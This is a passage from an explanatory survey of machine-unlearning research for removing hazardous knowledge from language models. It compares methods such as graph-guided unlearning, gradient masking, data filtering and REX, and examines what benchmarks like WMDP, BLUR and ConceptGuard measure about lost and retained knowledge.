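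To handle such cases, a developer would need to represent each derivation as a set of facts and look for a minimum-weight hitting set, either by solving an integer program or by rounding its linear relaxation.

A hazardous procedure usually requires many facts together. That could make removal easier, since losing any one essential fact would block the procedure. But it could also make the derivations harder to find, because a search would have to identify which combination of facts is sufficient. Wang and colleagues' tests on the Harry Potter novels do not show which effect would be stronger.

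### Can a developer weaken related examples instead?

A developer can also use connections between facts without identifying any derivations. The unlearning method in *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses a fact's neighbors in a knowledge graph to separate what the model should forget from what it should keep. On two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it scored 1.000 for forgetting and 0.839 for preserving other knowledge. The paper's benchmark separately tests whether a model reveals the fact through reasoning.

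Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, August 2026) used a graph to decide how strongly to unlearn each training example, because a developer's forget set may omit examples that reveal the same information as those it includes. Forgetting that Acme plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million does little good if another example gives the size of Acme's largest investment that year.

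In their graph, each point is a training example. The strength of a link depends on shared names, relations and values, on similarity of meaning, and on whether the two examples would push the model's outputs in similar directions during training. Scores start at the forget set and spread through the graph by the rule

$$r^{(k+1)} = (1-\rho)\,P^{\top} r^{(k)} + \rho\, s.$$

Here $r^{(k)}$ lists every example's score after $k$ steps, $s$ divides the starting score equally among the examples in the forget set, and $P$ gives the share of its score that each example passes to each neighbor. At every step, a fraction $\rho$ of the total score returns to the forget set, so distant examples receive little. Examples in the forget set get full forgetting strength, and up to 72 others with high scores get at most about a third of that strength.

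This calculation is easy because it doesn't have to choose the best combination of deletions. For the same reason, it does not ensure that any derivation breaks. Khan and colleagues note that if a target is supported by many weak links, each of the examples involved may fall just below the cutoff.

Ideally, they would select every example whose removal from the training data would make the target noticeably harder to recover. Testing this would require retraining the model once per example, and the test could still miss redundant examples. If two examples each reveal the answer, removing either one alone changes little. A witness-based method would require breaking both, and the graph may also select both because they resemble the forget set.

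Khan and colleagues compared their method with the same training applied only to the forget set. The table gives the percentage of probing questions that still drew out the target or something very close to it.

| Model and benchmark | What the model should forget | Forget set only | With related examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, TOFU | Whole answers | 93.3 | 46.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium, TOFU | A person's profile | 96.3 | 54.6 |
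| GPT-2 Medium, TOFU | Part of an answer | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium, PISTOL | Whole answers | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium, PISTOL | A person's profile | 26.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium, PISTOL | Part of an answer | 41.4 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU | Whole answers | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU | A person's profile | 25.1 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU | Part of an answer | 94.3 | 87.0 |

PISTOL is a benchmark of interconnected facts. Including related examples reduced leakage in every case, by 7 to 80 percentage points. But on TOFU, the model still revealed the target on more than 80% of the questions when it had to forget part of an answer and keep the rest. Dual-use knowledge may often resemble that case, with hazardous and ordinary facts in the same passage.

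The probing questions in these tests followed set patterns. When another model wrote new questions for the whole-answer test on GPT-2, the method reduced leakage by only 12 to 14 points, and more than 60% of the questions still got GPT-2 to reveal the target. Khan and colleagues also ran each training setup only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

No experiment has directly compared Khan and colleagues' method with DUMIC. Their method needs the original training examples. A company may have these for its own fine-tuning but is unlikely to have them for a model it downloaded. DUMIC needs only the model, and its cut breaks every path it finds, but it works only for facts that a search can arrange into paths.

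## Why does unlearning damage knowledge that has no logical link to the target?

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the date of a village fair. If the model knew nothing else about when the fair took place, it can no longer work out the weekday. Deletion theory predicts this loss, because the weekday follows from the date. But the model may also get worse at explaining why bread rises, which has no logical link to the date. This can happen because facts in a network share weights.

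Once a developer has chosen which facts to remove, any method that really removes them will cause the logical damage. The damage from shared weights depends on the model and the method, so choosing a better model or method could reduce it.

### How far does the damage spread?

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured damage at different distances from the target. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each set from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a version of its own predictions in which the words of the forget set are less likely.

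Their main measure was perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The table shows the average results for gradient ascent on Llama.

| Text | Perplexity after unlearning, as a multiple of the original | Drop in correct answers, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 9.3 |
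| Same topic | 3.80 | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 2.9 |

The last column comes from multiple-choice questions about the passages. The original model answered about 60% of these questions correctly. The model lost about one point of accuracy on unrelated topics for every three it lost on the target.

Gradient ascent has no retain term, so nothing in its loss protects other text. It was by far the most destructive of the three methods and raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set almost thirteenfold. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget set by 5% to 65%. But with every method and both models, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on text about the same topic and smallest on text about other topics.

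Two passages about the same subject may depend on the same facts, so damage within a topic could come from either shared facts or shared weights. Damage to distant topics is better evidence of shared weights, though a rise in perplexity there may partly reflect worse general fluency rather than lost facts. The drop in correct answers suggests that the model lost some knowledge too, but Su and colleagues tested this only for gradient ascent on Llama.

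### Can a developer predict the damage?

The damage also varied from one forget set to another, even with the same model and method. Su and colleagues therefore tried to predict it before unlearning. If $R$ is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before, they predict the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\log R(\text{other text})}{\log R(\text{forget set})}.$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means no damage to the other text, and 1 means as much damage as to the target. For the averages in the table, $\rho$ is about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

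They described each pair of texts with 80 measurements, such as length, variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning. None of the measurements came from inside the model or from an unlearned copy of it. They then trained three kinds of statistical predictor on nine topics and tested them on the tenth. The table gives the best predictor's $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for those no better than always guessing the average.

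| Method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| UNDIAL | 0.87 | 0.89 |

These figures somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve, because a developer would have to pick a predictor before seeing the results. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the worst of the three predictors reached only 0.26.

Su and colleagues recommend the predictors mainly for ranking forget sets by risk, but their ranking results are hard to reconcile. For UNDIAL, they report a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 across the two models when predicting topics left out of training, but 0.59 in a separate comparison on Llama with the same procedure.

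The most useful single measurement was the distance in meaning between the forget set and the other text, computed with a small separate language model. Unlearning did less damage when this distance was greater.

When two sets of deletions would lose the same number of conclusions, deletion propagation gives no reason to prefer either, but a developer could use a predictor like this to choose the set with less predicted damage to unrelated knowledge. This is an inference, and it may not hold for small deletions, because the tests used sets of 50 passages rather than three or four single facts.

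### Does shared structure cause the damage?

Similar texts may depend on the same weights, but they may also share facts, so a correlation between similarity and damage doesn't show which one causes the damage. A better test keeps the texts and the unlearning method the same and changes only the model's entanglement, which is how much two areas of knowledge share structure inside the network.

Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) makes such a test possible. For each training example, ordinary training calculates a gradient, which determines how much to adjust each weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this calculation by masks that depend on the example, so a developer can control which part of the network learns from which text.

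In one experiment, researchers let a model's training on the word "California" affect only one number in the representations that its middle layers pass on. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted training on those words. In this effect, which they call absorption, a part of a network that has specialized in a subject also picks up related material that nobody has labeled.

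*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of every layer for a subject that developers may later want to remove, such as biology. The method treats texts in three ways during training.

| Training text | Reserved part while the model reads | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | On | Reserved weights only |
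| A random 10% of other text | Off | All other weights |
| The remaining 90% | On | All weights |

Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removes most of the model's knowledge of biology. The earlier version of gradient routing blocked the gradient partway through the network, which also changed what other weights learned. Masking instead calculates the whole gradient, then discards the part for the weights that should stay the same.

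Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used masking to control entanglement rather than to remove knowledge. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. One was trained normally, and the other five used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. The longer a model was trained with masking, the more its internal representations of biology differed from those of other subjects. The largest change came between 40% and 60%.

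The researchers kept the reserved weights in place and applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to each model:

- Weighted gradient ascent adds retain training to gradient ascent and concentrates on words that the model predicts confidently.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values.

The table compares the models at the point where perplexity on biology had risen by about half. It shows how many times smaller the damage was in the least entangled models than in the model with ordinary training.

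| Method | Unrelated subjects | Medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 | About 4 |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 | Slightly smaller, within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 | No clear difference |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent. With weight divergence regularization, the margins of error overlapped on unrelated subjects too. That method never uses the forget set, which may be why separating biology from other subjects helped it less. RMU did so little damage to unrelated subjects in all the models that a fourfold difference matters little in practice.

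The neighboring subjects matter most for dual-use knowledge, and only one method showed a clear benefit there. They are a hard case because they share the most content with biology and were not in the retain set.

Wybitul and colleagues caution that masking may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. One is how well the models had learned biology. When Shilov and colleagues used masking throughout training, their model knew only as much biology before removal as an ordinary model would after 15% of the training. Weakly learned knowledge may be easier to remove. Masking also confines biology to a small set of weights, which alone could make removal easier.

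### Does it help to find where a model stores the target?

Developers of ordinary models don't know which weights hold a fact, so some unlearning methods try to locate the relevant weights and change only those. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of choosing weights with a random selection of the same size. On both models tested, the random selection gave a better balance between forgetting and retention.

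The three methods might simply have chosen the wrong weights. To rule this out, the researchers put the target in a known place:

1. They trained a model on the TOFU retain set, using all its weights.
2. They picked a random 10% of the blocks of weights thought to store facts, and trained only those blocks on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice from the resulting model, once by changing only these blocks and once by changing only a different random 10%.

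Changing the right blocks gave no reliable advantage over changing the wrong ones with any of four unlearning methods. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the average score for balancing forgetting and retention was 0.619 for the right blocks and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Changes in many different parts of a network can apparently stop it from producing a fact.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about location. They inserted the personal details of invented people into known weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then checked whether unlearning methods changed the weights that held the details to be forgotten. On their scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 when removing email addresses from the smaller model.

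The researchers also gave a simple method the correct location. It scored 0.915, made the model forget the addresses about as well as SimNPO did, and did less damage to the details the model was supposed to keep. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and prompted them repeatedly for the forgotten ones. The model unlearned using the correct location revealed the fewest email addresses, although the SimNPO model did equally well with phone and driver's license numbers.

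The main comparison in *LACUNA* does not show how much of this success came from the location, because the methods also differed in how they unlearned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues used the same unlearning method in both places, so their experiment better tests whether location improves the balance between forgetting and retention. But they did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the facts. Knowing the location may therefore make removal last longer even if it does not reduce the damage.

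The kind of model component that unlearning changes may matter too. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the durability of unlearning depended strongly on how they chose which components to change. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, reports fewer side effects when unlearning targets the components that carry out particular steps in recalling a fact.

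### How does masking compare with filtering the training data?

A developer who controls training can avoid the search by leaving out the hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only articles labeled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They trained all the models for the same number of steps.

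The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance. A high figure is good for biology, the removal target, and bad for the other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Neighboring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that filtering improved general knowledge, because the models trained on other text in the time saved. The paper lists the penalty of masking for general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

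Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking gives the better trade-off, because the masked model knew less biology at any given level of performance on other subjects. But in the finished models, masking had done over five times as much damage to neighboring subjects as the weak filter. The masked model knew as much biology as an ordinary model after 1% of the training, compared with 5% for the weak filter. A developer who wanted to keep the model's knowledge of medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter.

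Removal by filtering or masking was much harder to reverse than removal by unlearning. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it had as much biology knowledge as an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology text needed, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Weak filter | 85 |
| Strict filter | 92 |
| Masking | 92 |

Masking's durability may come partly from the model being slightly worse overall. The masked model and a weakly filtered model with equally poor general knowledge took about equally long to recover the removed knowledge.

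Masking has a clearer advantage when labels are missing. A filter lets unlabeled hazardous text through, and the model learns from it. Under masking, the reserved weights store much of what the model learns from that text. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabeled, the final model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens. A smaller share leaked through in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is also much easier to tell apart from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

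Labels can also mark harmless text as hazardous, and filtering with those labels causes collateral damage before the model has learned anything. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Using it removes more than 8% of the training data, most of it harmless.

### Can training make later removal cheap?

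Masking lets a company train one model and keep two versions, a full one for approved users and a public one without the reserved weights. But strict masking weakens the full version, so a company has to accept less complete removal to make that version useful. When Shilov and colleagues used strict masking, the full version knew only as much biology as an ordinary model after 15% of its training. Relaxing the masking raised that figure to 70%, but it also raised the public version's figure from 1% to 12%.

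*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. The method sends most of what the model learns about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language to a separate module for each. The company can then switch modules on or off for different users. One training run gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

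When half the labels were missing, the modules did better than filtering. With a subject's module switched off, models performed on that subject like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. But Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap heavily, as is usual with dual-use knowledge. The company also has to choose the subjects before training begins.

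How thoroughly a model learns a fact may also matter. In "grokking", a model starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports that examples a language model had learned this way were easier to unlearn than others. The result held for forget sets of 50 to 200 questions, but the language tests used only one small model and gradient-based methods.

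For a model that already exists, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, propose moving the knowledge first and deleting it afterward. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX has four steps:

1. Copy the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does.
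2. Train the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on ordinary text.
3. Delete the copies.
4. Use a light round of RMU to remove some of what is left.

The table compares REX with RMU alone on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before and after further training on ordinary instructions. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the hazardous questions again come from the WMDP test.

| Model | Hazardous biology, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
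|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 → 84.0 | 82.4 → 82.2 |
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 82.4 → 82.0 |
| REX | 32.4 → 42.8 | 77.2 → 78.7 |

RMU did no measurable damage to general knowledge, but its removal barely lasted. REX kept most of its removal but at first lowered the general knowledge score by about five points. REX's removal lasted less well on another model, Intern-S2, where the hazardous biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

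The comparison also favors REX because Jin and colleagues put the copied experts back during the further training to absorb any hazardous knowledge, then deleted them again at the end. A company can do this before it releases a model. Someone who downloads the public version and fine-tunes it has no such experts to delete, so these results do not show how well the removal would survive that fine-tuning.

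Most of the lost general knowledge was in subjects close to the target. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the general-knowledge questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline across the three models tested. Some of that loss may be logical, because answers in those subjects can depend on the deleted facts. Rearranging the weights cannot prevent logical loss.

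## What do unlearning benchmarks measure of hazard removed and knowledge lost?

Jin and colleagues located REX's damage by breaking down a general-knowledge score by subject. Many unlearning benchmarks report only two averages, one for knowledge the model should lose and one for knowledge it should keep. The questions chosen for the second average determine which kinds of damage a benchmark can detect.

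### What does WMDP measure?

Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in 2024 with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Publishing the most hazardous questions would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about knowledge close to the hazard: an earlier step toward it, a related topic or one component.

In database terms, most of these questions test source facts near the target, not the target. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into something dangerous. By the same reasoning, a removal could lower the score a lot and still leave one witness for the target intact.

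The researchers also held back 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information. Models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions are a proxy for more sensitive facts, though the private questions, like the public ones, test facts one at a time.

Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to check what knowledge the model kept. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

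| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous computer security | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The MMLU average barely changed, even though two models' virology scores fell to about the level of guessing. If all 57 subjects counted equally, Zephyr's 26.5-point drop in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

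In a more revealing test, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove harmless subjects from Zephyr. When they removed international and professional law, the score on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. The score on jurisprudence, a closely related subject that the model should have kept, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics did much less damage to econometrics, where the score fell from 45.6% to 41.2%. The results show that the damage depends heavily on the subject. They don't show whether the model lost premises that jurisprudence needs or whether jurisprudence merely shares weights with the removed subjects.

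The researchers did not try to remove hazardous chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

Newer papers report better trade-offs. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower scores than RMU on hazardous biology and computer security, with slightly higher MMLU scores, for Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. REX, also from 2026, brought a much stronger model fairly close to guessing level on hazardous biology, but the model lost some general knowledge. Scores this close to guessing leave little room for improvement, so it is becoming more informative to compare what else each method removes.

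Knowledge that appears to have been removed can also be recoverable, so a low hazard score does not prove deletion. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*.

### Why does an independent retain set miss lost conclusions?

Let $F$ be the set of all facts that appear in any witness for the target. A minimal deletion removes only facts in $F$, so a harmless conclusion survives every minimal deletion if it has a witness that uses nothing from $F$. If a retain set contains only such conclusions, every minimal deletion gets a perfect score, however many other conclusions it destroys. Such a retain set can still reveal damage from shared weights, which Su and colleagues detected using text on distant topics.

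In the surprise party example, suppose one method removes the fact that the 14th is a Saturday, and another removes the bookings for the cake, the hall and the band. Both also slightly damage unrelated knowledge. The scores in this table are invented.

| Questions (invented scores) | Before | Calendar fact removed | Bookings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday of the party | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 questions on unrelated subjects | 90% | 89% | 89% |
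| Weekdays of 20 other appointments on the 14th | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The two methods would score the same on a benchmark that covered only the party and the unrelated subjects. Adding the 20 appointments to the same average would barely separate them, at 87% and 89%. The benchmark needs a separate score for the dependent conclusions.

Retain scores also look better when the test resembles the method's training text. Unlearning did more damage to the neighboring subjects that Wybitul and colleagues left out of the retain set than to the rest, partly because nothing in the training protected the omitted subjects.

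### Which criterion does each benchmark approximate?

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for choosing and testing the forget and retain sets independently. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism and combines existing forget sets with new retain questions. The table compares both benchmarks with earlier ones.

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | What should survive | Do they share premises? |
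|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about some invented authors | Facts about the other authors, real authors and the world | Not by design |
| MUSE | Some of a collection of news or Harry Potter texts | The rest of the collection | Not by design |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology and computer security | MMLU and conversation | Probably, in a few subjects |
| RWKU | Facts about 200 famous people | Neighboring facts and a separate retain set | Some neighboring facts may |
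| BLUR | Forget sets from TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and a Harry Potter test | Mostly an unrelated question in the same prompt | No, by design |
| ConceptGuard | Harmful answers involving 68 concepts | Benign answers involving the same concepts | They share a concept, but nobody has checked premises |

TOFU, MUSE and WMDP come closest to the source criterion. They count the stored facts lost outside the forget set and weight every question equally, regardless of what else depends on the fact it tests.

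RWKU comes closer to the view criterion because it tests facts connected to the person being unlearned. Hu and colleagues wrote new retain questions for BLUR instead of using RWKU's, since unlearning a person might properly remove some of those connected facts. That was sensible for their purpose, but under the view criterion, questions about connected facts are the most useful.

Of the six benchmarks, ConceptGuard is the closest to the view criterion, but a harmful and a benign answer about the same concept may depend on entirely different facts. EDU-RELAT does record which facts imply which, but it measures the loss of facts, not the loss of the conclusions they support.

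### What are knowledge holes?

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer well before unlearning but not afterward. They call these failures knowledge holes.

To test for knowledge lost near the target, a language model wrote benign questions about keywords from the forget set. If a harmful text mentioned mixing two substances, for example, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in a recipe. An automated filter then removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10, with a 1 typically meaning the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

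| Method | Questions near the target graded 1 after unlearning | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 75.2% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set and irrelevant answers | 38.5% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| NPO with retain set | 31.7% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |

Before unlearning, none of the answers got a 1. The RMU model failed on questions as harmless as how virology relates to other sciences, while its MMLU score fell by only about one point. TruthfulQA scores rose for the other three methods, probably because its questions were the retain set. RMU had a different starting model and forget set, so the table can't be used to compare it with the others.

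Ko and colleagues also trained a model to write new questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly. In the final sets of these questions, between 82% and 99% of the answers scored 1. These percentages don't measure how much knowledge the models lost, because the researchers kept only questions that had already produced very bad answers. But the results show that the models can fail on questions well outside the standard tests.

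Knowledge holes are mainly evidence of damage from shared weights, because a model that had lost only a premise should output a wrong answer or "I don't know", not gibberish. The filter also removes many of the questions most likely to share premises with the target. For RMU, it cut 1,000 questions to 105, probably because the forget set came from research papers with plenty of harmless content. A view-side test may need some of the 895 discarded questions.

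Trying to repair the holes caused new problems. When Ko and colleagues retrained one unlearned model on the questions it had failed, its share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10% with one training method and to 90% with another. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again from the start. The share of questions near the target that were graded 1 began at 38.5% and was 8.1%, 65.2% and 27.6% after three successive rounds, and each round produced new holes elsewhere. Adding known failures to the retain set may therefore never make it broad enough.

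*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to models that also process images. It takes general patterns from the answers in the forget set, such as giving step-by-step solutions, and builds tasks around them on benign topics.

### What happens when harmful and harmless material overlap?

BLUR puts a question from the forget set and an unrelated question into one prompt, such as one about Harry Potter and one about a different series of novels. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the unrelated question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. They compared five unlearning methods on three forget sets. This overlap was two to six times lower when the prompt also contained the forget question than with the unrelated question alone.

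Part of that drop may come from the format, because any model might shorten or reword its answer when given two questions at once. Hu and colleagues do not report the original model's scores on combined prompts.

Another of their tests avoids this problem by replacing one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term common in the forget set. The right answer stayed the same, and finding it required no hazardous knowledge. Accuracy hardly changed for gradient ascent and NPO, but fell from 61% to 50% for RMU. RMU had apparently impaired the model's answers wherever certain words appeared. Deleting a row from a database, by contrast, affects only the results that depend on that row.

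Some questions also have no obvious place in either set. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about the medical use of a dangerous toxin.

ConceptGuard addresses such cases with 2,583 pairs of questions and answers, each with a harmful answer and a benign one about the same concept, such as cybersecurity. Kale and Harris took the harmful answers from an existing dataset, had GPT-5 write the benign counterparts, and checked these by hand. They trained models on both halves and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful half. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, for gradient ascent with a retain set.

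| Model | Harmful half: trained, then unlearned | Benign half: original, trained, then unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 → 0.12 | 0.18 → 0.70 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 → 0.11 | 0.27 → 0.72 → 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 → 0.08 | 0.39 → 0.68 → 0.12 |

The models lost the benign answers almost as completely as the harmful ones, even though the benign answers were the retain set. Their scores fell below the original ones, so unlearning removed more than the extra training had added. The measure compares wording and can miss a good answer that is reworded, but rewording alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

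Kale and Harris also had a model score the answers for helpfulness and harmfulness, and subtracted the second score from the first. By this measure, all four unlearning methods they tested fell well short of a model trained only on the benign half. How well a model separated the two uses depended more on the concept and the model than on the unlearning method.

Deletion theory suggests one reason concepts might differ. A deletion can separate the harmful answer from the benign one if they depend on different facts, but not if both need exactly the same facts. In that case, the model can only refuse the harmful question and answer the benign one. ConceptGuard does not record which case applies to each pair, so a poor score may reflect a poor method or an impossible task.

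### How well does Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning separate them?

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, which Ronchetti published in October 2026, tries to protect benign uses directly. It runs benign questions from a dual-use field through the model and records the representations that certain layers receive. It then finds a small set of directions that account for most of these representations and blocks any weight change that would affect those directions.

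Let the columns of $V$ be those directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and training proposes the change $\Delta W$, the method uses

$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

For a representation $h$ that lies entirely along the protected directions, $(I - VV^{\top})h = 0$, so $W'h = Wh$ and the layer's output stays the same. Most representations lie partly outside those directions, and the layer's output for that part can still change. In the main tests, the protected directions accounted for 95% of the squared length of the benign representations.

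Ronchetti changed only the last quarter of the layers. When he used 100 benign questions, the protected directions took up about 8% of the available dimensions there, leaving most of the dimensions free for unlearning.

The main version of the method runs gradient ascent on hazardous computer security texts under this restriction. Ronchetti tested it on 519 ConceptGuard pairs he had kept out of training. The table gives percentages before and after unlearning.

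| Model | Answers harmful requests | Hazardous computer security, % correct | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

On Qwen, the method greatly reduced harmful answers but removed almost none of the knowledge that WMDP tests. Ronchetti concludes that it mainly steers a model toward refusals it already tended to give. SmolLM almost never refused before unlearning and did not start to afterward. Granite lost most of its measurable hazardous knowledge, but its MMLU score also fell by 20 points.

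The evidence that benign knowledge survived is weak. All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the benign questions, but the test records only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right. Granite answered 99.8% of them even though its MMLU score collapsed. Training Qwen the same way without the protected directions caused no loss on this measure either, so the test cannot show that the protection helped. Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU or NPO.

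### What would a view-side benchmark need?

No benchmark discussed here counts the harmless conclusions that a model loses because they share premises with the target. A benchmark that counted them would need three things that are given in deletion theory: a map of which facts support which conclusions, a set of harmless conclusions that depend on some of the target's premises, and a weight for the value of each harmless conclusion.

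The example with Ann and Bob shows how the map would help. Four minimal deletions would each remove the target, Ann's access to payroll. Bob's access to the notes survives all four, so losing it would indicate spillover. Ann's access to the notes, Ann's access to the plan and Bob's access to payroll each survive some minimal deletions but not others, so we can use these conclusions to distinguish a careful removal from a careless one.

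The benchmark could then subtract the damage that was unavoidable. Let $L$ be the set of harmless conclusions the model lost, $w(v)$ the weight of conclusion $v$, and $\text{lost}(T)$ the harmless conclusions that a working deletion $T$ would remove. The avoidable damage is

$$\sum_{v \in L} w(v) \;-\; \min_{T} \sum_{v \in \text{lost}(T)} w(v).$$

With equal weights, a method that makes Ann lose both the notes and the plan does one unit of avoidable damage, because the best deletion loses only one result. Finding the smallest possible loss is NP-hard in general, but the benchmark's makers would need to compute it only once per target, and an integer program may be fast enough.

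A negative score would be a useful warning. Suppose a model no longer outputs that Ann can read payroll but still infers that she can read the notes and that Bob can read payroll. According to the map, the model must still have Ann's membership of g1 and g1's access to payroll, which together imply the target. Either the removal was superficial or the map is missing a way to reach one of the harmless conclusions. Existing benchmarks would reward the model for keeping both harmless conclusions.

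The test could also separate logical damage from spillover by putting the missing premise in the prompt. If a model can't name the weekday of a dentist's appointment on the 14th, the tester could tell it that the 14th is a Saturday and ask again. A model that now answers correctly probably lost only the premise. If it still fails, unlearning may have damaged something else, such as its ability to combine facts.

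The weights would be the part most open to dispute. How often people ask a question is easy to measure but a poor guide to its value, since a doctor may urgently need a rare fact. Experts could assign the weights instead, and the benchmark could report whether other reasonable weights change the ranking of methods. If they do, the result depends on a value judgment that the developer should make openly.

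### Could anyone afford to build and publish one?

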